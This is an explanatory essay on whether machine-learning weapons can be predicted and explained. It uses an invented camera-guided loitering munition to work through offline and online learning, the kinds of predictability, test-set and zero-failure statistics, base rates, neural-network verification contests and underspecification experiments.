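# Can machine-learning weapons be predicted and explained?

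## What a learned weapon is, and what it means to predict or explain one

A machine-learning weapon is a weapon in which a model trained on data performs a function that affects whom or what the weapon attacks. The model is a program that turns inputs, such as camera images, into outputs, such as the label "tank". Engineers write the training software, but they do not write the rule that separates a tank from a tractor, which the model learns from examples. This is why people ask how far anyone can predict what such a weapon will do, or explain afterwards why it did it.

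Machine-learning weapons overlap with autonomous weapon systems and are easily confused with them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a sensor reading triggers a strike when it matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who launches the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

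A weapon can fit the definition without using artificial intelligence. Landmines fit it, and so do some of the guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 49 systems that met the ICRC's definition. In another 50, target-recognition software only advised a human, who decided whether to attack. Most autonomous weapons at the time ran on simple hand-written rules.

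A learned model can also be part of a weapon that a human fires. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an image model that wrongly flags a person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video and sees that the person carries no weapon. The paper points out that if the same model is inside an autonomous weapon, the mistake can lead straight to an attack.

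### From labelled images to a weapon

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Some existing types home in on enemy radar signals. This section's invented example instead carries a camera and a neural network that sorts vehicles into five classes: tank, armoured carrier, truck, bus and tractor.

Its makers start with 200,000 aerial photographs, each of which a person has labelled with the class of the vehicle. This collection is modest compared with ImageNet, a well-known public database for training image classifiers, which held over 14 million labelled images according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The network consists of layers of simple computing units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight.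 The first layer takes in the pixels, each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds the results, and the last layer gives five scores that sum to 1. The weights are random at the start, so the scores are meaningless.

Training then repeats a short loop:

1. **Prediction.** The network processes a photograph of a tank and gives "tank" a score of 0.20.
2. **Error.** The training software compares the scores with the human label. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A perfect score of 1 would give an error of 0.
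3. **Adjustment.** For every weight, the software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error: *new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error*.

After one such step, the same photograph might score 0.25 for "tank", with an error of 1.39. The software moves on to other photographs and repeats the loop many thousands of times. No one ever describes a gun barrel or a caterpillar track to it. The weights come to respond to barrels if barrels help to lower the error, but sand may lower it just as well if most of the tank photographs happen to show desert.

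The engineers check the network on photographs that they kept out of training, and at some point they stop training it, though the ICRC's 2019 report notes that it is hard to know when training is complete. They then freeze the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and copy them into the munition. This is called offline training. Running the finished network takes far less computing power than training it did. UNIDIR's primer gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Its developers used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and 64 more to train the network, but the finished program played on four. The finished network also does not need the training data, so the photographs stay with the manufacturer.

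The network is only one component, and other software turns its scores into action. In the example, the munition dives only if the "tank" score stays above 0.9 for ten frames in a row, the vehicle is inside a box that the operator drew on a map, and less than 40 minutes have passed since launch. Standing orders restrict it to areas that civilians have left. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, recommend treating such weapons as "systems of systems" for this reason. Even if the network's weights stayed the same, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 would change which vehicles the munition attacks, and a dirty lens might too.

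An older air-defence system, by contrast, follows a hand-written rule and fires if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain trajectory. An engineer can read that rule and work out what would satisfy it, including objects that are not missiles. Being able to read the rule does not make the weapon safe. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could intervene, and the ICRC stresses in its 2019 report that even rule-based systems can surprise their users in a complicated environment.

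Given the same pixels, a network with frozen weights produces the same scores, apart from small rounding differences between chips, so chance inside the network does not explain the contrast. The difference is that the network has no readable rule. Nobody can look through millions of weights and list the images that would score above 0.9 for "tank". *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) attributes the unpredictability of frozen systems to thin coverage and overfitting. Coverage is thin when, for example, the training collection holds few photographs of buses in snow, and the network's output for a snowy bus could then be almost anything. Overfitting occurs when training fits the quirks of particular photographs so closely that the result does not carry over to new ones.

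### Four cases: what can change after fielding

Much confusion about learning weapons comes from treating them all as if they learned all the time. A little notation helps. The network's output depends on the current image *x*, on any stored memory *s*, and on the weights *w*:

*output = f(x, s; w)*

With **frozen weights** and no memory, only the input *x* varies. Every munition in the batch contains the same network, so testing the network in one munition tests it in all of them.

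With **retraining between missions**, the makers collect footage from the first month of use, add pictures of tanks with improvised cage armour, train again and send out a second version. The weights change all at once, on a known date, and engineers can test the new version before anyone launches it. But in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the UN weapons talks, the ethicist Wallach (2016) argued that every corrected error and added feature can alter behaviour in ways that only more testing reveals, and that no military can afford this testing for systems under continual upgrade. This objection is about cost, so it is weaker where an update is small or the testing is largely automatic.

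In **online learning**, which legal writers also call in situ learning, a weapon keeps training during the mission. Suppose the munition photographs a distant vehicle, flies closer and identifies it with high confidence as a truck. Its software could then treat "truck" as the correct answer for the earlier, distant image and adjust the weights. After half an hour the weights would differ from those the engineers tested, and two munitions launched together would no longer have the same weights. Wallach considered it impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, civilian developers usually keep training and use separate because combining them leads to more errors. None of this shows whether any fielded weapon learns this way.

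The remaining case is **fixed weights with retained state**, where the system carries memory from one task to the next. The munition might keep a list of places where it has already found armour and search those first, or require fewer matching frames there. The same image can then lead to a dive on Tuesday that it would not have caused on Monday, so fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. To an outside observer this looks like learning, although the weights have not changed. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, says that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own "internal states" and may also be able to change its "transition rules", which govern how it moves between states. Retained state changes only the internal states, while online learning changes the transition rules. Testers can wipe the memory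 or set it to a chosen value before a trial, but they cannot test everything it might contain.

A single weapon can combine several of these. Our munition could receive new weights every month and build up a memory in between.

### Can a learned system be understood only at a given moment?

People often claim that any understanding of a machine-learning weapon soon goes out of date. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, comes close to this claim in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*. It argues that people can foresee what a learning machine will do only if they know what it has learned, and that its designers can neither control nor predict its experiences after it leaves their care. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president went further in a joint appeal in October 2023, describing machine-learning algorithms in general as "fundamentally unpredictable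 software" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

The claim bundles together three different kinds of change, and they do not all apply to every system.

*The weights may change.* They change during online learning, and under retraining they change only when a new version goes out. Frozen weights don't change, so a copy of the munition's network stored today will compute the same scores in ten years. Keeping a copy of each version, with a record of which munition carried it, solves most of this part of the problem.

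*The retained state may change.* In that case, a snapshot of the weights doesn't capture everything that determines the weapon's behavior. An investigator who recovers the network from the wreckage but not its memory may be unable to reproduce the decision to dive. Designers can log the memory, or clear it before each flight and accept some loss of performance.

*A network's surroundings can change while the network stays the same.* Snow falls, crews weld cages onto their tanks, and farmers start driving surplus army trucks. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use no longer match those of training or testing. The test results then lose some of their value as evidence. In war, an opponent will often cause the shift deliberately, with decoys and camouflage. Hand-written rules don't prevent this problem either. A landmine's mechanism stays the same for decades,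 but its consequences change completely when soldiers leave a field and families return to it.

The snapshot claim also depends on the assumption that the system can be understood at the given moment. Suppose the engineers have the frozen weights on a disk and have wiped the memory. They can run the network on any image, but they still have no readable account of how it tells tanks from tractors. For a system of this kind, the network's opacity is a bigger difficulty than the passage of time.

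### Three kinds of predictability, and why none of them is reliability

"Predictable" has several meanings in this debate. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, separates three.

**Technical predictability** is how closely performance in use matches performance in testing. If the munition's network labels 95% of vehicles correctly in trials, its technical predictability is high if it labels 94% correctly over the front and low if it labels 60% correctly there.

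**Operational predictability** is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions, such as whether a munition will dive at a lorry crossing a bridge or pass it by and circle again. Those actions depend on the network and also on the route, the light and everything else the munition encounters.

**Predictability of effects** is how well people can anticipate the results of using the weapon, including whom it harms. The munition may identify a tank correctly and dive as designed, but the blast may still kill patients in a clinic next door the operator did not know about.

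The clinic example shows that a system can surprise people without malfunctioning. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) make the general point that predictability concerns what a system will do, and that the problem covers both correct and incorrect outcomes.

Reliability is a separate measure of how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. The ICRC's 2019 report uses the landmine to distinguish it from predictability. A mine may be reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and the rule by which it works is easy to state, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The report also distinguishes narrow predictability, which concerns the process, from broad predictability, which concerns the outcome. The broad sense is close to Holland Michel's predictability of effects. The narrow sense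 has more to do with understanding the mechanism, which machine learning makes harder.

A weapon can fail rarely and still fail in ways that nobody foresees. Suppose the engineers test the munition's network on 10,000 new photographs and it gets 9,900 right, so its reliability on that test is 99%. Suppose also that the other 100 photographs were the only ones of tractors pulling hay wagons, and the network labelled them all as tanks. On farmland at harvest time, 30 of every 100 vehicles might be tractors pulling hay wagons. The network would then be right only 70% of the time, even though its weights had not changed and the 99% figure was accurate for the test conditions.

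That is bad, but it is foreseeable if someone looks through the errors, and the commander can forbid the munition near farms at harvest. Suppose instead that the 100 errors are a bus here and a truck there, all in ordinary light, with nothing visible in common. The reliability is still 99%, but operational predictability is worse because nobody could give the commander a useful instruction.

Some errors never appear in testing. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems are liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", meaning that some failures are certain to happen, but no one can say beforehand which ones. Spazian and colleagues note that it may therefore be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a harm that no one could specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a reason to expect harm. Neither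 argument shows how often such failures occur, which has to be measured and will differ from one system to another.

All these kinds of predictability come in degrees. Blanchard and colleagues describe a spectrum and doubt that real weapons will lie at either end. A weapon's position on the spectrum also depends on how people use it. If the operator shrinks the munition's search box from 100 square kilometres to one and cuts its flight from 40 minutes to five, the munition will meet fewer unfamiliar things and the operator will know more about what is in the box. Its effects become easier to predict, even though the network is the same.

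### Explaining a model, explaining an output, and to whom

People predict what a weapon will do before it acts, and mostly explain its behaviour afterwards. They can do one without the other. The ICRC's 2019 report compares reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error, to a drop of water that lands on an unknown mountain. An observer can be fairly sure that the drop will end up in the lake below, but cannot predict its route or retrace it afterwards.

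Explanations also differ in scope. An explanation of the whole model describes how it behaves across many inputs, such as that the munition's network relies heavily on the outline of the tracks and the colour of the ground. An explanation of one output covers a single result, such as why this image of a bus scored 0.93 for "tank". That explanation may be of little use for the next bus, and a description of the model's general tendencies may not be enough to establish what happened in a particular case.

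Either kind of explanation can sound convincing and be wrong. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output. Suppose the munition hits a bus, and an analyst concludes that the network mistook the bus's long, low shape for a hull. If the real cause was the sandy road, the engineers will add more pictures of long buses to the training set without fixing the fault.

What counts as a useful explanation depends on who needs it. In the case of the munition:

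| Who asks | When | What this person needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | During development and before each new version | Which features of an image drive the scores, and which faults to repair |
| Operator | Before launch and in flight | Whether the network's labels hold in today's terrain and weather, and when to call off the attack |
| Legal reviewer | Before the state adopts or modifies the weapon | Whether users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects in normal use |
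| Investigator | After a strike | Which image, version, memory and human decisions led to it, and what the users could have foreseen |

An image that highlights the pixels with most influence on a score might help the engineer. It would be of little use to an operator with a few seconds to decide, and it would explain only part of the strike to the investigator, since the 0.9 threshold and the decision to launch were also causes. Spazian and colleagues expect an assessment after use to examine why the system behaved as it did, and also whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, proposes a legal requirement that the workings of such systems be intelligible. The group expects this to help both the officials who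 review a weapon under development and the people who later judge its use.

### How the question entered arms control

Governments began international talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Predictability was not a standard term in the talks at first. In his 2016 statement, Wallach explained that the delegates needed to define it because engineers had long judged weapons by their reliability, which was no longer enough for machines that were becoming more autonomous and able to learn.

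The vocabulary remained unsettled for some years. UNIDIR announced Holland Michel's study in September 2020 with a press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), which described a "black box dilemma" and "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. By then the subject was already central to the talks, and in 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed that call in August 2026, a few months before a conference to review the treaty (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). In the same month the ICRC (2026) commented on the treaty expert group's draft report on its sessions since 2024. It welcomed the areas of agreement recorded in the draft but said that several critical elements were still missing.

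## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about a trained network

Nobody can read the rule inside a trained network, but engineers can count its mistakes on new examples. They can then use probability theory to put a limit on how far off that count is likely to be. Formal verification, a separate branch of mathematics, can sometimes prove that a network never does a particular thing. Both kinds of guarantee depend on conditions, some of which can easily fail in a war.

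### What a test set proves

Suppose the engineers draw 10,000 new photographs at random from the conditions in which the munition will fly, and the frozen network labels 100 of them wrongly. The observed error is 1%. The true error, meaning the average over all the photographs that those conditions could produce, remains unknown, because another random draw would have given a slightly different count. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Seldin (2025) proves in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, limits the gap between the two. For *n* test cases,

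*chance that observed and true error differ by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)*

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

*ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)*

For 10,000 photographs the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the true error is below 2.4%. The 95% means that for at most one random test set in twenty would the measured error differ from the true error by more than the margin.

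The formula does not depend on the network's size or how it works. A hand-written rule and a network with a billion weights get the same margin, so opacity is no obstacle to measuring an average error rate. The number of photographs needed is a bigger obstacle. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wider margin than necessary when errors are rare, because it has to hold for any error rate. For 100 errors in 10,000 photographs, an exact calculation puts the true error rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

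The photographs must be new to the network. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not automatically hold when engineers train and test a classifier on the same data. Seldin compares this to a team picking its archer by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck. Training likewise picks weights from an enormous number of candidates, and overfitting happens when the chosen weights fit the training data by luck.

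Retraining raises the same difficulty more slowly. Suppose the makers release a new version every month for two years and test all 24 on the same 10,000 photographs. For all 24 margins of error to hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, each has to widen from 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, which is still useful. But this works only if nobody uses the test results to build the next version. Once the engineers add training photographs because of mistakes they saw on the test set, they need new test photographs.

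Other bounds use only the training data, and they loosen as the set of candidate models grows more varied. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, applied one in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. For a deep network of modest complexity, they found that guaranteeing that error in use stays within 1 in 100,000 of error in training would take about 10¹⁵ examples. They called the approach "theoretically correct but practically intractable". Tighter bounds have since appeared for some cases, but using a separate test set still takes far fewer examples.

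### What a clean record proves

Test programmes for dangerous equipment often aim for no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of no failures is very nearly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

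The number of tests needed grows quickly at the low failure rates that matter in weapons. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the exact formula to software that reads financial documents and gives 2,995 cases without an error to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises that to about 47,000, and if the engineers repair the fault, they have a new system and must start counting again. Nobody launches 30,000 munitions to test a design, so most of these trials would have to run on stored images or in simulation.

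*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. The warning matters more for subgroups. If the 10,000 photographs include 30 buses in snow and the network gets all 30 right, its failure rate on snowy buses could still be almost 10%.

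A system may also have a clean test record because its developers calibrated it to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers. This is easy to do with a detector. If the developers raise the munition's threshold from 0.9 to 0.9999, it will pass almost any test for false alarms because it will hardly attack anything, even tanks. Testers therefore also need to measure the share of tanks it finds at the same threshold.

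### Which changes break the guarantee

All these bounds assume that the test cases are independent, that conditions in use match test conditions, and that the weights stay the same. Each of the three kinds of change behind the "given moment" claim breaks one of these assumptions.

A bound obtained by testing assumes that the tested network is the one in use, which is no longer true once the weights change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Defense Department and two of its research partners, treats learning after fielding as a form of internal drift and calls for periodic re-testing. A new test after retraining restores the bound, but in online learning the weights in use at the moment of attack have not been tested.

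*Changing surroundings* break the assumption that conditions match. The margin of 1.4 points applies only to the conditions in which the photographs were taken, and the formula gives no margin for others. Experiments have found that error rates can rise sharply when conditions change.

*Changing retained state* breaks independence because what the munition met earlier affects how it treats the next vehicle. Independence can also fail without any memory. If the engineers take all 10,000 photographs on one foggy morning, they have a good estimate for that morning and almost no information about other weather. Ten thousand frames from 50 flights may give little more information than 50 cases if each flight followed the same few vehicles. Seldin stresses that dependence can make the guarantee false, not just unproven, because the observed average of some dependent cases never settles on the true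 average, however many cases the tester collects.

All three assumptions can hold for a frozen network without memory in stable conditions, and when they do, an old test result is as good as a new one.

### Why most alarms can be false

An error rate does not tell the operator how likely a particular alarm is to be right. Suppose the detector flags 99% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of all other vehicles. In a region where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, 10,000 vehicles include 100 tanks, which set off 99 alarms. The 9,900 other vehicles also set off 99. Half of the alarms are false, and the share depends heavily on how common tanks are:

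| Tanks among all vehicles | Correct alarms per 10,000 vehicles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The network, its threshold and both of its error rates are the same in every row. A detector's recall is the share of targets it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision would be 99% on a test set made up half of tanks, but that figure would be badly misleading over a country road.

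Delseny and colleagues describe a related problem with converting errors per object into failures per hour, the unit safety engineers use. The result depends on how often the system encounters objects. A car's vision system that misses one obstacle in 1,000 fails about 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it encounters an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it encounters one an hour.

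A better network helps, but its false-alarm rate must be very low. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank and nine in ten alarms must be correct, the network can mistake only about one in 9,000 other vehicles for a tank. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate requires testing the network on about 27,000 photographs of other vehicles without a single false alarm. Changing the mix of vehicles the munition encounters may be easier. If standing orders restrict it to areas that civilians have left, tanks make up a larger share of those vehicles, which can improve its precision more than months of retraining.

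The munition's rule of ten matching frames filters out errors caused by flicker and glare, but it helps much less with a vehicle that the network consistently mistakes for a tank. If errors in different frames were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per frame would fall to 1 in 10²⁰ over ten frames. But the frames show the same tractor in the same light a fraction of a second apart, so whatever fools the network in one will probably fool it in the next.

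### When one mistake leads to the next

Unlike the network discussed so far, a steering network influences what it sees, because each movement determines the next view. Suppose the munition's makers train a steering network to copy human pilots, a method called imitation learning. On views like those the pilots had, it makes a wrong movement once in 1,000 steps, and a flight lasts 100 steps. If one mistake did not make others more likely, the makers could expect an average of 0.1 wrong movements per flight.

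However, a wrong turn may bring the munition to a view that no pilot ever had, because the pilots did not make that turn. The figure of 1 in 1,000 does not cover such views, and in the worst case every later movement is wrong too. A mistake at step 1 then costs 100 wrong movements, a mistake at step 2 costs 99, and so on. With an error rate of ε per step and *T* steps, the expected total is at most

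*ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²*

The middle expression gives about five wrong movements per flight, fifty times the naive estimate. The result is usually stated as the simpler limit εT², which gives ten. Doubling the length of the flight quadruples this limit.

This is a worst case, and real systems often do better. If the munition returns to familiar views within a few steps of any mistake, the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the flight. Designers can encourage this by letting the network fly, asking pilots what they would have done in the situations it reached, and retraining it on their answers.

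The same problem affects systems that do not steer. Seldin gives the example of software that predicts congestion on a computer network. If operators reroute traffic because of a prediction, the prediction stops being true. In war, enemy drivers who notice that munitions search the roads will move into the woods, and the photographs of tanks on roads will no longer match the battlefield.

### Proofs that cover every input

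Testing checks a network on a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification treats the network, with its weights fixed, as a mathematical function and tries to prove a statement about every input in a stated set. A proof covers every input in that set, including ones nobody expected, so it needs no assumption about how often each input occurs.

Most verification tools work by tracking ranges. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For example, a tiny network might send an input *x* through one such unit and −*x* through another, then add the results. If *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, the property to prove might be that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit gives a value between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges allows outputs of up to 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the problem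 into two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, the second unit gives 0, and if *x* is negative, the first unit does. In both cases the other unit gives at most 1, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds.

Each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid most of these splits, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed input violates the property by running the network on it, but finding such an input is as hard as any problem with quickly checkable answers.

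Verifying a network is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or c". The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A network can add up one such expression for each condition in the puzzle, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can reach the number of conditions. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to verify.

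Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never give the advice "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property took more than four days of computing. The property held for 41 networks, and the method gave no answer for the other four. The developers planned to retrain one network after the method found an input for which its advice was inconsistent with the table it was meant to reproduce.

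One property failed in 35 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for. The engineers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A proof shows only that a network satisfies the property someone wrote down, and none of these properties guarantees that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

Tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest annual contest between them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The aircraft networks are still among its tasks, now with a limit of about two minutes per case:

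| Networks | Property | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 aircraft networks, about 13,000 weights each | Advice follows ten stated rules | Three tools settled all 186 cases: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Image classifier with 138 million weights | Label survives slight changes to anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 | One tool proved all 18 cases |
| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 weights each | Label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | One tool reported proofs for all 200 cases, the next best for 123 |
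| Indoor object classifiers, up to 7.4 million weights | Label survives a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | Three tools settled 99 of 100 cases |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million weights | Label survives small pixel changes | No tool proved any of the 45 cases; the best found counterexamples in 36 |

The main limit is thus now the properties that engineers can specify, rather than the size of the network. For the aircraft networks, an engineer can describe a dangerous situation in five numbers. For images, the usual property is local, meaning that the label of one particular photograph will not change if its pixels change slightly. A camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre is negligible for a munition that flies several metres between frames.

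A commander would want a guarantee that the network labels every picture of a tank "tank" and never gives that label to a picture of a bus. Nobody can state this property mathematically, because that would take a mathematical definition of all pictures of tanks. The makers trained a network because they had no such definition. Delseny and colleagues had the same difficulty with pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users, and if "person" replaces "pedestrian", then "person" must be defined.

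Training a network so that local proofs succeed also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained specifically to be provable, which sort small images into ten classes. One labels 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and for 66% of images a tool could prove that the label is correct and stays the same when each pixel value shifts by up to 2 steps out of 255. A comparable network trained for shifts of up to 8 steps labels only 57% of ordinary images correctly, with proofs for 35%. A military buyer seems very unlikely to accept the second network's low accuracy in exchange for its proofs.

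The tools can be wrong. The contest counted one wrong or unsupported answer for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The 200 proofs for the vision transformers deserve some caution because the people who set the task had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a wrongly reported proof would probably go unnoticed. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds at every step, so an input very close to a boundary may fall on one side in the proof and on the other in the munition. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

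Kapusta and colleagues write that for modern models such as deep networks "there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behavior". This is fair for networks that recognise vehicles in photographs. The main exception is small controllers with a few measured inputs. Designers can also surround a network they cannot verify with simpler software that keeps it within set limits, and prove properties of that software. In all these cases the proof applies to only one set of weights, so someone has to run the verification tool again after each update.

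### What a guarantee for online learning covers

Mathematicians can give guarantees for systems that never stop learning while assuming little about the world. These guarantees limit *regret*, which Seldin defines by comparing the learner's performance with that of whichever rule in a restricted set did best in hindsight.

Suppose the munition carries ten frozen networks, each trained for a different terrain. For every vehicle it picks one of them at random, with better odds for those it trusts more, and uses that network's label. It then learns the right answer and lowers its trust in every network that was wrong. With *N* networks, *T* vehicles and a suitable rate of adjustment, a standard result says

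*expected mistakes ≤ mistakes of the best single network + √(T ln N / 2)*

For ten networks and 10,000 vehicles, the last term is about 107. If the best network would have made 200 mistakes, the munition's expected number of mistakes is at most 307, or about one more per 100 vehicles than the best network. This bound holds for any sequence of vehicles, even one that an opponent fixed in advance to cause mistakes. Unlike the test-set bound, it does not require current conditions to resemble past ones.

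However, the limit applies only to the total. All 107 extra mistakes could come in the first hour, or all could involve buses, without violating it. It also doesn't restrict the outcome of a single attack, because with *T* set to 1 the formula allows 1.07 extra mistakes, and only one is possible. And if none of the ten networks can tell tractors from tanks, the munition may do nearly as well as the best of them and still attack tractors.

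A weapon also has trouble meeting the theorem's conditions. The learner needs feedback after each vehicle on which networks were right, but a munition that dives is destroyed before it can receive any, and one that flies past may never get it. If the feedback covered only the network it had used, the corresponding bound would rise from 107 extra mistakes to about 680. A munition that treats its own later label as the correct answer, as in the earlier example of the distant truck, has no such guarantee, because that label may be wrong. The theorem also applies only to shifting trust between fixed networks. The usual regret bound for adjusting weights step by step requires an error surface shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks do not have.

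### Whether undecidability makes prediction impossible

According to a more sweeping argument from computability theory, a learned weapon is unpredictable in principle because no method can determine what programs will do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

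Undecidability theorems do not rule out verifying a frozen network, because they concern programs that may run forever with unlimited memory, while a network that labels an image performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops. For ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties is NP-complete. Every NP-complete problem is decidable, so a method exists that always reaches the right answer, though it may take too long to be practical.

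Turing's undecidability proof uses a program that consults a supposed universal predictor about itself and then does the opposite. But if a munition can compute for only 40 minutes before it runs out of fuel, a predictor with more time and the same inputs can run a copy and see what it does. This works even if the munition has memory and learns in flight, provided that the copy includes its memory, its updates and any random numbers it uses. Undecidability could arise only for an idealised system with unlimited memory and time, which no weapon has.

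The theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. They are compatible with proofs about particular programs, and programmers have verified many pieces of software since 1936. The theorems apply to hand-written programs as well as learned ones, so they cannot show that learned programs are less predictable.

In practice, running a copy of the network requires the inputs, and before launch nobody has the images that the camera will record over the next 40 minutes. The number of possible images is finite but too large to check them all. A proof could replace that check, but it would require someone to specify what a tank looks like in pixels.

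## Experiments on networks that are fixed before use

When a network is fixed before use, its surprises come from inputs that nobody tested beforehand. Researchers can test some of these inputs in a laboratory. Most of the experiments below used public photographs, games or text, but one, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, used radar images of military vehicles.

### Networks that pass the same test and then differ

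Training begins with random weights, and the software usually shuffles the photographs at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, tested whether networks that differ only in their seed and get the same test score are interchangeable. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also prepared 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on another, much bigger image collection.

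They ran all these networks on ordinary test photographs, on the same photographs with artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

| Test | 50 standard networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
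| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

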